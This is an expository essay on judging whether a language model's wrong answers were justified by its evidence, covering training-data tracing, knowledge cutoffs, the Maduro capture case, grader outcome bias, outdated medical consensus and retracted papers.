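The results were different for computer code, where models sometimes import packages (ready-made pieces of software) that do not exist. The share of these package names that appeared in the searched text ranged from 38% for OLMo (28 of 73) to 72% for Llama-3-70B (21 of 29).

A name can appear in the data without the data supporting its use. When Ravichander and colleagues read some of the matching documents, they found that some names belonged to deprecated packages, which their makers no longer recommend. Others were files inside somebody's own project, or came from programs in other languages. A model that suggests a deprecated package may have followed good evidence that went out of date. But Llama-3-8B also tried to import "your_module", which looks like a placeholder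 meant to be replaced. Seeing a placeholder in example code is not a good reason to import it, so a grader has to read the matching text as well as count the matches.

### When the training data are closed

Most developers do not publish their training data. Of the eight models in the package study, only OLMo had public data. Ravichander and colleagues used the public web-text collection C4 as a stand-in for the Llama models' data, and OpenWebText for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They acknowledge that this makes their results less accurate. For GPT-4, they found 13 of 25 package names in OpenWebText, but GPT-4's real training data were almost certainly much larger and may have contained some of the other 12.

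Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in for the model's training data. They check long answers only against Wikipedia and leave out web searches, because searching would mean comparing the answer with the latest facts instead of what the model had learned. Their questions about invented things, such as the Storyhouse bookstore, avoid the problem of training data being closed, since no training text could describe those things.

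Their marking of short answers does not fully match their definition, though. They generate each question and its gold answer from a section of a Wikipedia page, and they count any attempted answer that is incorrect or unverifiable as a hallucination. If another page in the training data supported such an answer, it would not be a hallucination by their definition, but they would still count it as one.

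A grader who has to use Wikipedia should choose a version of the page from before the model's cutoff, which is possible because Wikipedia keeps old versions. The record should say that the model's exposure to the page is an assumption. It is also worth checking whether the page changed in the year or so before the published cutoff, because a model's knowledge of a source may stop well before that date.

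When a model's training data is open, a grader can search it for the wording of the model's response. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI. The tool finds the longest stretches of a response that appear word for word in the training data, keeps the most distinctive ones, and shows up to ten documents for each. For one model, it searches 3.2 billion documents and takes about 4.5 seconds to trace a typical response. In one example, the model links the Space Needle in Seattle to the 1962 World's Fair, and the user can open documents that contain the same words.

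A match does not establish that the evidence supported the answer, because the document might be fiction or might repeat a claim in order to refute it. OLMoTrace's developers warn users not to treat matching documents as supporting evidence or as the cause of what the model wrote.

The absence of a match proves even less, because a model can repeat a fact in different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows how easily matching can fail for code. When the names inside a piece of code change, OLMoTrace can match only short fragments, which appear in many documents, and the true source no longer ranks first. For passages longer than 15 tokens (words or parts of words), OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method on a measure of how highly the true source ranked. Searching for the facts is therefore more useful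 than searching for the model's wording. The grader can search for both the right and wrong answers, then read a sample of the results.

### Evidence the model could not recall or did not look up

Suppose the right answer was in the training data, but the model cannot produce it however anyone asks. It is unclear whether the model had that evidence. One reason to say it did is that otherwise a badly trained model would have less evidence and might get more credit for its errors. But text that left no trace in the model cannot help it answer anything, and we would not usually call a person unreasonable for not using something she read years ago and has completely forgotten.

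In most cases this makes no difference, because losing the right answer does not give a model evidence for a wrong one.

A model may learn a common falsehood but lose a rare correction. For example, a thousand pages might give the wrong date for a battle, while one careful article corrects it. The grader could test whether the model retained the correction by asking about the battle in several ways, or by asking directly whether historians have revised the date. If the model then describes the correction, it had the evidence and failed to use it. If it never does, it seems fairest to treat the wrong date as justified, because the model followed all the evidence it could use, and to report the lost correction to the developer as a separate fault. Treating such answers as justified would be a bad rule for training, however, because a model could gain credit by remembering less.

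It is also hard to decide whether a model's evidence includes what it could have looked up. If everything on the web counted, a model with a search tool would almost never make a justified error, and grading answers by evidence would be nearly the same as grading them by truth. But if only the documents it read counted, a model's errors could be excused because it never searched.

A sensible compromise is to count as evidence what an easy search would have found, if the model had a reason to search. The word "latest" in the question gives it a reason, as does a date in the prompt long after the training cutoff. If a chatbot had web search but didn't use it before denying that Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, had been captured, it would probably fail this standard. The grader should also try to limit the search to pages that existed when the user asked, since a search today may find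 an answer that nobody had published then.

### Whether the model followed its evidence

Some researchers would object to calling any model's answer justified. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue that language models form no beliefs and do not evaluate evidence. In their account, a model produces true and false statements the same way, by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text. When an answer is true, they say, it is because the likely wording happened to match the facts or because something outside the model constrained it.

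This is a strong claim about how models work, and many researchers would dispute it, but evidence-based grading does not depend on whether it is true. A grader can ask whether the record supported "Tokyo" without deciding whether the model believed it, just as meteorologists can ask whether the available measurements supported a computer's forecast without thinking that the computer believed it. However, the grader cannot conclude that the model answered "Tokyo" because the record supported it.

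Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested how closely a model's confidence follows what it reads. In *From Evidence to Belief*, they gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with different kinds of evidence and asked the models how confident they were. The table shows GPT-4o's results on science questions.

| Evidence in the prompt | Average confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73% |
| Correct and relevant | 98.6% | 91.5% |
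| Irrelevant | 86.1% | 70% |
| In conflict with the right answer | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Right answer reached by luck or bad reasoning | 90.2% | 88% |

Good evidence raised the models' confidence, as it should. Irrelevant evidence lowered it by about six percentage points, though it should have made no difference. The models also reported more confidence when the evidence was more detailed or came from a better source, but their answers were not always more accurate.

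GPT-3.5's average confidence on mathematical word problems rose from 74% to 93.1% when the prompt contained false working, while its share of correct answers fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. The confidence figure refers to whatever answer the model gave, so GPT-3.5 had probably adopted the false working. Accepting a false claim from the prompt could be reasonable when the question is about an obscure historical fact, because the model has little other evidence. It is harder to defend in mathematics, where the question contains everything needed to check the working. GPT-3.5 dates from 2024 or earlier and newer models may do better, but a grader should not take high confidence as a sign that the evidence was strong.

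Asking a model for its reasons is of limited help. A stated rationale can direct the grader to a document or date worth checking, and it can reveal a mistake. But it may not be why the model gave its answer. Ravichander and colleagues gave models prime numbers and asked whether each was prime. The models had to answer yes or no first, then give the factors if they answered no. Llama-2-7B said that 8089 was not prime and gave factors that multiply to 936. This explanation is wrong, and because it came after the answer, it probably wasn't the reason for the answer.

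A plausible rationale is harder to interpret because it may describe what led to the answer, or the model may have produced it afterwards to fit. It also does not prove that the training data contained the sources it mentions. When Ravichander and colleagues asked GPT-4 for academic references supporting false claims, about a third of the titles it gave did not appear in Semantic Scholar, a large index of research papers. The grader should therefore record the rationale as part of the answer and count a source as evidence only after finding it.

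### Graders who know the answer

Even with a complete record, graders may judge the evidence differently once they know the answer is false. Turri tested this in the second experiment of *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification*. He reused the story of Maria, whose inventory lists a watch in both versions, though she has it in only one. This time he asked whether her evidence justified her in thinking, or in saying, that she had the watch.

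The final sample had 399 people. When the inventory was right, 93.1% said that her evidence justified her. When it was wrong, only 35.2% did, although she had read the same entry. The wording of the question made a large difference.

| Answer choices | Inventory wrong: thinking | Inventory wrong: saying | Inventory right: thinking | Inventory right: saying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Does justify" or "does not justify" | 70.8% | 40.4% | 100% | 98% |
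| "Actually does justify" or "only seems to justify" | 19.6% | 10% | 90.6% | 83.3% |

Turri concludes that people consider an assertion justified only if it is true. He prefers the "actually" and "only seems" choices because they discourage people from taking Maria's point of view. But "only seems to justify" is a natural way to describe evidence that turned out to be misleading, so these choices may have pushed people towards judging by the facts. Or people may have meant to judge her evidence but been unable to ignore what they knew. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because everyone who read the false version knew that the inventory was wrong.

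Research on decisions makes the last explanation more plausible. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) ran five studies in which students read about medical decisions and gambles and learned the outcomes. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, yet they rated the thinking as better and the decision maker as more competent when the outcome was good, an effect called outcome bias. The first study had only 20 participants, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated it with 692 people for *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* and again found that the outcome affected ratings.

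None of these experiments involved grading language models, but graders are in a similar situation. A grader who compares an answer with the gold answer first learns whether it is right, then has to judge the evidence as if she didn't know. If Turri's results carry over, graders would mark many justified wrong answers as unjustified. The bias would also help lucky guesses, since weak evidence may look better when the answer is true.

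### Hiding the gold answer

The obvious remedy is to hide the gold answer from the person or model that judges justification. One grader can check whether the model's answer is true, while a second sees only that answer and the evidence record and decides whether the record supported the answer. The second grader should receive true answers as well as false ones. Otherwise, it could infer that every answer it receives is false.

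Whoever prepares the record still needs the gold answer, because they can't search the training data for the right fact without knowing what it is. That person should not judge the case, and should include what the search found for several possible answers, because passages about only one alternative would reveal the gold answer to the judge.

Hiding the gold answer does not help much if the grader already knows it, and most people know that Paris hosted the Olympics in 2024. For simple questions, the person preparing the record can replace the names. The grader might read that City A hosted the Games in 2021, that City B was due to host them in the summer of 2024, and that the model's data ended in September 2023. She then has to work from the evidence. This would be difficult to do in a long document full of recognisable details. It may also help if the grader writes down what the record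 supports, and how strongly, before she sees the model's answer.

The question should ask about evidential support and avoid words that invite a judgement about the facts. "Does this record support thinking that City A hosted the latest Games, and how confidently?" is better than "Was the model right to say this?" In Turri's experiment, asking about thinking, with plain answer choices, came closest to separating evidence from truth, but nearly 30% of participants still denied that a wrong inventory justified Maria, so the answer should be hidden even when the question is carefully worded.

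A blind grader, who doesn't know the right answer, is less likely to notice that something is missing from the record. Someone who knows the answer can review the record after the verdict and add what is missing, such as an earlier news report or a search tool that nobody listed. The completed record should then go to a new grader who hasn't seen the right answer.

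## Answers overtaken by events after training

Later events can make a well-supported answer false, as they did with the answer "Tokyo". But an old training cutoff does not excuse every wrong answer about recent news.

On 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. At 8:35 that morning, US Eastern Time, Garcia Cano and Toropin (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the United States said it had captured him and flown him out of the country. Within hours of the raid, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it, and ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen."

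Wired called such answers "expected behavior", according to *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), a Columbia Journalism Review article by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, so its training data could not have included a raid 16 months later. Gary Marcus, a critic of language models whom Wired consulted, similarly writes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that models without outside help are inevitably stuck in the past. He adds that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the same mistake.

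The Tow Center blames the product instead. On 5 January it asked ChatGPT the same question, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the old training data cannot have prevented a correct answer. The Tow Center concludes that ChatGPT is inconsistent about when it searches. Searching takes time and computing power, so chatbot companies use automatic routing to decide which questions need it, and they don't disclose how the routing works. Since OpenAI advertises that ChatGPT will choose to search when a question calls for it, the Tow Center considers the failure a "product defect".

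The second test is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it seems. Marcus got corrected answers a couple of hours after the first reports of the mistake, and he suspected that OpenAI had already patched it. A patch may have changed the routing for this question from reliably wrong to reliably right. Either way, a system with the same old training data could answer correctly if it searched.

A grader has to decide whether she is grading the model or the whole product. If separate routing software kept the model from searching, the model lacked the evidence a search would have found, and the failure belongs to the product. Something like this may have happened at Perplexity, whose chatbot also denied the capture. A spokesperson told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used fewer resources on the answer. The user gets the same false answer either way, so it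 is fair to judge a product by what an easy search would have found. Accurate reports were already online when Wired asked.

### Old data as part of the evidence

Even without a search tool, the model was not justified in answering "That didn't happen," because a model's evidence includes the fact that its data are old. Recent training data contain plenty of text about knowledge cutoffs, so a model has reason to expect that it has missed some news, even if the prompt doesn't give the date.

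The absence of reports is evidence against an event only if the event would have left reports in the training data. If a user claimed that US forces had captured Maduro in 2022, a model with data up to September 2024 could safely deny it, because thousands of articles would have mentioned it. For a capture in January 2026, the data would contain no reports whether or not it had happened.

Language models can make this mistake even when they search. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) describes a fake-news detector that treated finding no reports of an event as evidence that it hadn't happened, even though news outlets might have used different words for the event or the search might have covered the wrong dates. Another detector, which judged videos by their content alone, was too sceptical of unusual but genuine events, and in one case concluded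 that 29 February 2024 did not exist.

A model can sometimes use general knowledge to reject a claim about recent events. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) sought false claims about events that a model knew nothing about. Of the 240 false claims in the final set, the model said it had no reliable basis for judging 108, but that general knowledge was enough for 122. For example, it did not need recent news to reject a claim that the World Economic Forum implants microchips in people. The model's accounts of its own reasons may be inaccurate, but the distinction is useful. General knowledge does not rule out the capture of a president by foreign forces, since US forces invaded Panama in December 1989 and had its ruler, Manuel Noriega, in custody within weeks.

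The table applies this to four possible answers from a model that has data up to September 2024 and no search tool.

| Answer | Did the evidence support it? |
|---|---|
| "As of my training data, which end in September 2024, Maduro is in office." | Yes |
| "Maduro is probably still in office." | Yes, if the user has not mentioned a capture |
| "Maduro is in office." | Only in part, because he could have left since the cutoff |
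| "Maduro has not been captured." | No |

A single reply can contain both supported and unsupported claims, so a grader should mark them separately. Perplexity told Wired that Maduro was president "as of late 2025", which CJR accepts as technically accurate. But without any basis, the reply also said that no credible reporting supported the question's premise and suggested that the user had seen misinformation.

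*AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline questions they can't answer, has a similar rule for questions that need current information. A model counts as abstaining if it declines because it has no up-to-date information, or if it gives an approximate answer with a disclaimer about its cutoff. The same answer without the disclaimer does not count. A grader should also check that the disclaimer affects the answer, because "My data end in September 2024, but Maduro has not been captured" is no better supported than the denial alone.

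### How likely the old answer is to be true

How much a model should hedge depends on how often the fact changes. Suppose that a certain kind of office changes hands at a rate of 20% a year. After one year, there is an 80% chance that the person in office at the cutoff is still there. After 16 months, the chance is

0.8^(16/12) ≈ 0.74, or about 74%.

With no other information, a model should therefore be about 74% confident that the same person is in office. That justifies saying "He was president in September 2024 and probably still is", but not "He is president", which would be false about one time in four.

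The 20% rate is an assumption, but a plausible one for facts that change. In *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, Zhang and Choi (2023) used 322 questions whose answers depend on the date. The answers to 157 of them changed between 2018 and 2021, which is about 20% a year at a constant rate. Their questions covered more than political offices, so a grader should look for a rate that suits the question.

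| Share of such facts that change each year | Still true after 6 months | After 16 months | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97% | 93% | 86% |
| 20% | 89% | 74% | 51% |
| 50% | 71% | 40% | 13% |

Details of the case can change the estimate. Maduro had been president since 2013, so a lower rate of leaving office might have been reasonable. At 10% a year, the chance that he was still in office would have been about 87%. A constant rate is also a poor guide when a change has a known date, such as the end of a final term.

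For scheduled events, it helps to distinguish what was planned from what happened. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) includes instructions for grading answers that should use only what people could have known by a given date. Under these instructions, an answer may say that a later event was planned or announced, but not that it took place. A model that infers from today's date that a planned event is over should still leave some room for doubt, since events can be postponed, as the Tokyo Olympics were from 2020 to 2021.

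Zhang and Choi automated a version of this reasoning. They trained small models to predict how long a fact would stay true. If a question-answering system had been trained longer ago than that, they lowered its confidence in the answer. In tests on two systems, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 50% to 60%, though it did not give the systems newer facts.

Some questions depend on the date without mentioning it. *LLMLagBench* describes a test in which Llama 3.1 70B was asked, indirectly, whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood required intervention. The European Union had made that level its limit in February 2024, after the model's cutoff. The model used older US standards with higher limits and did not mention that its information might be out of date. Safety limits change less often than office-holders do, but a doctor or employer who acts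 on an old one could harm somebody. Briefly noting the date of the information would have been worthwhile even if the limit was very likely still current.

### When the user reports the event

Wired assumed in its question that the capture had happened, which was itself evidence that it had. A model should not accept everything a user tells it, but a report like this should change its estimate of whether the event happened.

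Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model puts the chance that US forces have captured Maduro since its cutoff at 1 in 1,000. A user then asks about the capture. People sometimes ask about events that never happened, because they have seen a hoax or want to test the chatbot, but many more people ask about an event of this size if it is real. If the question is 1,000 times as likely when the capture has happened, the odds of a capture rise from 1:999 to 1,000:999, a probability of about 50%. The chance that Maduro is still in office falls from 74% to about 37%, if a captured president counts as out of office.

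The probability of a capture is still about 9% under the more sceptical assumption that the question is only 100 times as likely if the capture happened than if it didn't. That is far too high to justify answering "That didn't happen." Specific details in the question, such as the date of the raid or a news agency's headline, should usually raise the estimate further.

If the model can search, it should. If it can't, a good answer would be that it cannot confirm the capture because its data end in September 2024, that Maduro was president then, and that the user should check a current news source. This is useful whether or not the report is true. Agreeing outright would also be a mistake, because the model would have only the user's word for the claim.

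### Why the cutoff is hard to fix

These estimates depend on when the model's information ends, which may differ from the published cutoff. In 2024, Cheng and colleagues found part of the reason in RedPajama, a collection of training data. It included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model they tested, trained on this data, best matched Wikipedia from mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia pages in the data were versions from before 2023. Many came from mass downloads of the web, which contain old copies of pages, and the software for removing duplicates had missed many of these copies because they differed slightly.

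The results were different for models trained on the Pile, an older collection. The Wikipedia content they had learned matched the March 2020 copy in the Pile. The Pile's creators had deliberately repeated that copy three times and used less text from mass downloads.

If a model gives the answer from the 2019 version of a page when its training data also contained the 2023 version, the answer was not overtaken by events after training. It is usually better to treat such an answer as a failure to recall or use the newer information, even if most of the copies in the data supported the old answer. Copies of one old page are not independent evidence, and a later version should normally count for more.

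*LLMLagBench* later tested newer models with 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and found similar problems. The table compares the dates when scores dropped with the cutoffs the developers gave and those in the models' own answers.

| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer | Date or dates when scores dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
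| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Claude Sonnet 4 scored an average of 1.25 out of 2 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 for events between then and December 2024, and 0.05 for later events. It refused nearly half of the questions about the middle period. A grader therefore can't assume that the model knew about an event in mid-2024, even though the developer's cutoff was later.

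Asking a model for its cutoff is unreliable, since GPT-OSS-120B's answer was about two years too early. Asking about particular events is more informative. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* asked a model for the year of each of 20 events and any specific facts it could recall, then excluded the 12 events it reported knowing reliably. The paper relied on the model's own reports, but a grader can check the specific facts. She could ask about several events on the same subject from the months around the change, in a new chat without search.

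A model can also have weak knowledge of an event that happened months before its published training cutoff. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, noticed that Anthropic's instructions to Claude 4.6 included the statement that Donald Trump was president and had taken office in January 2025. Willison explains that the model would otherwise deny this, partly because it had learned of Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic removed the statement for Claude 4.7, which has newer training data. But the published training cutoff for Claude Opus 4.6 is August 2025, seven months after the inauguration. If that date is right, denying that Trump was president would be a failure to recall, because the training data should have included many reports of his presidency.

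### When the model does not know today's date

To determine how old its data are, a model also needs the current date. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested which year models treat as current in two ways. They asked models directly for the year, and they gave them openings such as "In 2024 there" and checked whether the next word was more likely to be in the past tense, like "was", or in the present or future, like "is" or "will". They took the first year for which the past tense was less likely as the model's present.

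Across 13 models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, the year implied by the verbs was on average within about ten months of the training cutoff. Cheng and colleagues' method was off by 2.7 years on the same models. After training on example instructions and replies, models also tended to give a year close to the end of their data when asked directly. A model may therefore respond as if no time has passed since training when the prompt doesn't include a date.

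Putting the date in the prompt helps, but not always enough. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested a small model that had trained with such dates, giving it each year from 1900 to 2250. When asked for the year, the model answered correctly 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. The largest Qwen3.5 model they tested always gave the right year, and its verb tenses matched in 53.3% of cases. Most of these years were far from the present, which makes the test harder than ordinary use. Still, a model may state today's date correctly and then describe last year's events as if they were in the future.

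A grader should count a date in the prompt as evidence even if the model fails to use it. Otherwise, the model would get credit for ignoring the date. If the prompt has no date, the model should still allow for the age of its training data.

The grader needs the prompt from the actual conversation. Anthropic publishes its instructions to Claude, but *System prompts* says the published version is for some chats with web search turned off. Users can also switch models during a conversation, so Anthropic tells Claude that earlier messages may correctly mention a different knowledge cutoff. The evidence record should include which model wrote the answer and whether it could search the web.

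### Marking the date with the answer

A grader can learn more about an answer by also checking its dates. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs*, with questions such as who currently holds an office. They told the models to include the dates they relied on, such as when the person took office. In one example, a model named the right Swedish monarch but gave the wrong start date for his reign.

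Kim and colleagues tested eight models on questions from Wikipedia data. On average, the models got 56.9% of answers right, but 35.2% when the correct date was also required. GPT-4o ranked first on answers alone, with 73.9%, but Llama 3.1 70B ranked first when the dates also had to be right, with 56.7% to GPT-4o's 48.8%. These models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how current ones perform.

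If an out-of-date answer includes the person's correct starting date, the model probably had real information about the person and did not invent the answer. A wrong starting date is a reason to check how much the model knew, but it doesn't prove that the model guessed the name. Many people know who the king of Sweden is without knowing when he came to the throne.

A starting date also does not show how recent the model's information is. For that, the answer needs an "as of" date. In Kim and colleagues' test, a phrase like "As of 2025" was irrelevant to the score, but it matters for deciding whether a wrong answer was justified. A grader could mark three things separately:

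- whether the answer is true now;
- whether the facts and dates in it were right at the time it refers to;
- whether it made clear how recent its information was.

"Tokyo, in 2021, as of September 2023" would fail the first check in December 2024 but pass the other two.

The "as of" date in an answer has to match the model's evidence. *LLMLagBench* includes a question about when the boxer George Foreman died (21 March 2025). It says a model might reasonably reply, given its training data, that he "is still alive as of 2025", but it counts a high score for that reply as a grading error because the reply does not match the correct answer. If the model's data ended in late 2024, though, the reply also claimed more recent information than the model had, and "He was alive as of late 2024" would have been justified instead.

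### Deciding whether the answer was justified

For a false answer about something that changed, a grader can take these steps:

1. Find out when the fact changed, and whether the model's data on that subject ran that far. If they did, the error is probably a failure to recall.
2. Check whether the system could have searched and had a reason to. If an easy search would have found the change, the product's answer was not justified. If the model itself had no access to search, judge the model's wording separately.
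3. Look for other signs of a change in the prompt and training data, such as today's date, an announced schedule or a report from the user.
4. Estimate how likely the old fact was to be still true, given those signs, the age of the data and how often such facts change.
5. Compare that estimate with the wording. A dated statement is justified if it was true on that date, and "probably" is justified if the old fact was more likely than not to hold. A flat statement about the present needs a very high probability.
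6. If the answer denied a recent event, check whether the model had evidence that would rule the event out. If it only lacked reports of the event, the denial was not justified.

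## Answers that repeat an expert consensus since abandoned

An answer can also become outdated because experts change their minds. In 2014, reviewers for Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical research, concluded that probiotics (live bacteria taken as a supplement) protect very premature babies from necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease. They wrote that the evidence "strongly supports a change in practice". In 2023, reviewers of the same question rated the evidence as low to moderate certainty and called for more large trials. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) reports that the model Mistral 24B, when asked the question, answered that probiotics can reduce the risk and cited the 2014 review.

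"Tokyo" was a true answer until the Paris Games, but an abandoned consensus may never have been true, so adding a date helps less. "As of 2014, probiotics prevented the disease" is as likely to be wrong as the same claim without the date, because the effect of probiotics on babies did not change between the two reviews. But "In 2014, Cochrane reviewers concluded that probiotics prevented the disease" is true whatever later trials find.

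When a model answers "Tokyo", its training data usually contain no report of the Paris Games taking place. When experts change their minds, however, the old view may fill decades of textbooks, articles and websites, most of which stay online uncorrected, while the new view appears in a few papers. A model can then repeat the old view even though the correction was in its training data.

Vladika and colleagues found signs of this imbalance in Dolma, the public training data of the model OLMo 2, where the titles of older Cochrane reviews generally appeared more often than those of recent ones. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found a matching pattern in models' answers. Models were less accurate about the recommendations of newer medical guidelines, and their scores fell gradually with the guideline's year of publication instead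 of dropping at the knowledge cutoff. A model may therefore have learned little from a correction published a year or two before its cutoff.

### Testing such an answer

A grader can ask four questions:

1. When did the consensus change? Look for the guideline, review or court ruling that replaced the old view, and check that experts really agreed on the old view beforehand.
2. Was that before the model's cutoff? If not, the model could not have learned of the change from its training data.
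3. How visible was the change? If major guidelines, textbooks or news reports had adopted the new view well before the cutoff, repeating the old one is a failure to recall. If only a paper or two had, ask the model directly whether experts have revised their view, to see whether it retained the correction.
4. Did the answer present the matter as settled? Even a model that could not have known of the change should not sound more certain than the experts were.

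Suppose a parent asks two models whether probiotics reduce the risk of the bowel disease. Neither can search the web. The first model's training data end in June 2022 and the second's in June 2025. The example assumes that the 2023 review was the first sign of the change. In a real case, a grader would have to check for earlier updates. The table shows judgments of three possible answers.

| Answer | Data end in June 2022 | Data end in June 2025 |
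|---|---|---|
| "Reviews so far indicate that they do, though new trials could change that." | Justified | Not justified, because reviewers had already changed their conclusion |
| "Yes, this is settled." | Too confident | Not justified |
| "A Cochrane review in 2014 concluded that they do." | True, and a fair summary | True, but leaves out the newer review |

The first answer is identical in both columns. It accurately describes the evidence the first model had, but the whole answer, including its hedge, is out of date for the second model because it presents something that happened two years before that model's cutoff as a future possibility.

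A Cochrane review is easy to find, but it is only one document. If the second model's answers never reflect the review, however the grader words the question, the first answer deserves the same benefit of the doubt as the wrong battle date, where a model had failed to retain a rare correction. An answer that says "This is settled" fails whether or not the model retained the review.

Mistral's actual answer falls between the two columns. Vladika and colleagues put the cutoffs of all their models in 2023, so Mistral may or may not have seen the new review. The newer reviewers thought the evidence too weak to guide practice, but they did not conclude that probiotics fail. Mistral was therefore wrong about how good the evidence is, though the claim that probiotics work could still turn out to be true.

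### Changed medical conclusions

Vladika and colleagues collected 16,501 Cochrane reviews and turned each into a question with one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once, and the verdict had changed for 512 of those. The researchers asked eight models these 512 questions without giving them any documents. Between 32% and 41% of each model's answers matched the old verdict.

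These figures are weaker evidence of outdated knowledge than they look. A model that picked one of the three verdicts at random would match the old one a third of the time. Six of the eight models scored better against the old verdicts than against the new ones, but by less than five points out of 100, and Llama 3.3 scored 7.4 points better against the new ones. Also, 237 of the 512 old verdicts were "not enough information", so a model that repeats one of those is not repeating an abandoned consensus.

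Some answers that look outdated don't match the older consensus either. Vladika and colleagues present as outdated knowledge Llama 3.3's answer that research did not recommend routine use of malaria-prevention drugs for people with sickle cell disease in areas where malaria is common. In 2006 Cochrane reviewers found very little direct evidence either way, and in 2019 they concluded that the drugs were beneficial. The answer matches neither review. Before classing an answer as outdated, a grader should check that it matches the old consensus.

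Guan and colleagues' test better separates outdated knowledge from guesswork. They compared successive versions of medical guidelines and wrote 721 multiple-choice questions. Each offered the current recommendation, an outdated one, two plausible invented ones that appeared in neither version, and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1%. It chose one of the two invented recommendations only 2.9% of the time, so most of its outdated answers probably came from knowledge of the old guideline.

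When Guan and colleagues asked models what a guideline from a particular earlier year had recommended, the models scored between a quarter and about half of what they scored on current guidelines. If old text outweighed new text in what the models had learned, they should have found these questions easier. Perhaps they had learned the recommendations without learning which year each belonged to. A grader therefore can't assume that the old view prevailed just because it had more time to spread.

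A model may also repeat old advice when the prompt contains newer evidence, in which case its training data does not justify the error. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 revisions, giving them the earlier recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases but fully incorporated it into its advice in only 77.9%. The gap includes minor omissions, and 91.6% of the answers were still clinically correct. The researchers examined the errors of a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, in more detail and found outdated content in 5.9% of its answers. Telling it to prioritise the revised evidence reduced this to 4.3%.

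Graders may miss these answers because the reasoning can be sound and the studies real. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that outdated cancer advice is harder to detect when a model backs it with evidence that was valid under earlier standards. A grader therefore has to look up when the advice changed.

### Retracted papers

A journal may retract (withdraw) a published paper because of fraud or a serious mistake, for example. The retraction gives the grader an exact date and usually a stated reason. The reason matters because a paper retracted for plagiarism or duplicate publication may still have sound findings. Even when the data were faulty, other studies may support the same claim. And a single paper is rarely a consensus, so a model that stated the paper's finding as settled may have been too confident even before the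 retraction.

In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (2025), Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to assess the quality of 217 widely discussed papers, most of them retracted, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. They then asked the model ten times whether each of 61 claims from retracted papers was true. They left out papers that journals had withdrawn purely for duplication or ethical breaches. About two-thirds of the model's answers were positive.

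They ignored the model's cutoff because they reasoned that a user needs to know whether a paper stands today. That is a truth-based standard, but it makes little difference to the verdict here. Of the 173 papers in the set that journals had fully retracted, 161 were retracted before October 2023, when the model's training data ended.

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three newer models directly whether each of those 161 papers had been retracted. All three had cutoffs at least nine months after the last retraction, and none could search the web. In 82% to 88% of cases, they wrongly answered that the paper had not been retracted.

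The models had learned of some retractions, though. All three correctly identified the same 14 retracted papers, when chance would have produced about one shared answer or none. They also very rarely called a sound paper retracted. But the prompt included the instruction to answer "from its title and abstract", and they often replied that the text gave no sign of a retraction. They may have followed this instruction instead of using what they remembered, so the test could understate their knowledge. To test whether a model remembers a retraction, a grader should ask about it without limiting the model to a text.

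A model can also be right about a retraction by luck. When Thelwall's models correctly identified a retracted paper and gave any detail about why it was retracted, the explanation was usually wrong. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test in which Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers, made up of 50 retracted papers by the anaesthetist Joachim Boldt, 50 of his papers that still stand, and 32 by other people named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's unretracted papers, compared with about 4.5% of the papers by others. The chatbots seem to have relied partly on Boldt's reputation, which is some evidence about his papers in general but doesn't show which ones were retracted.

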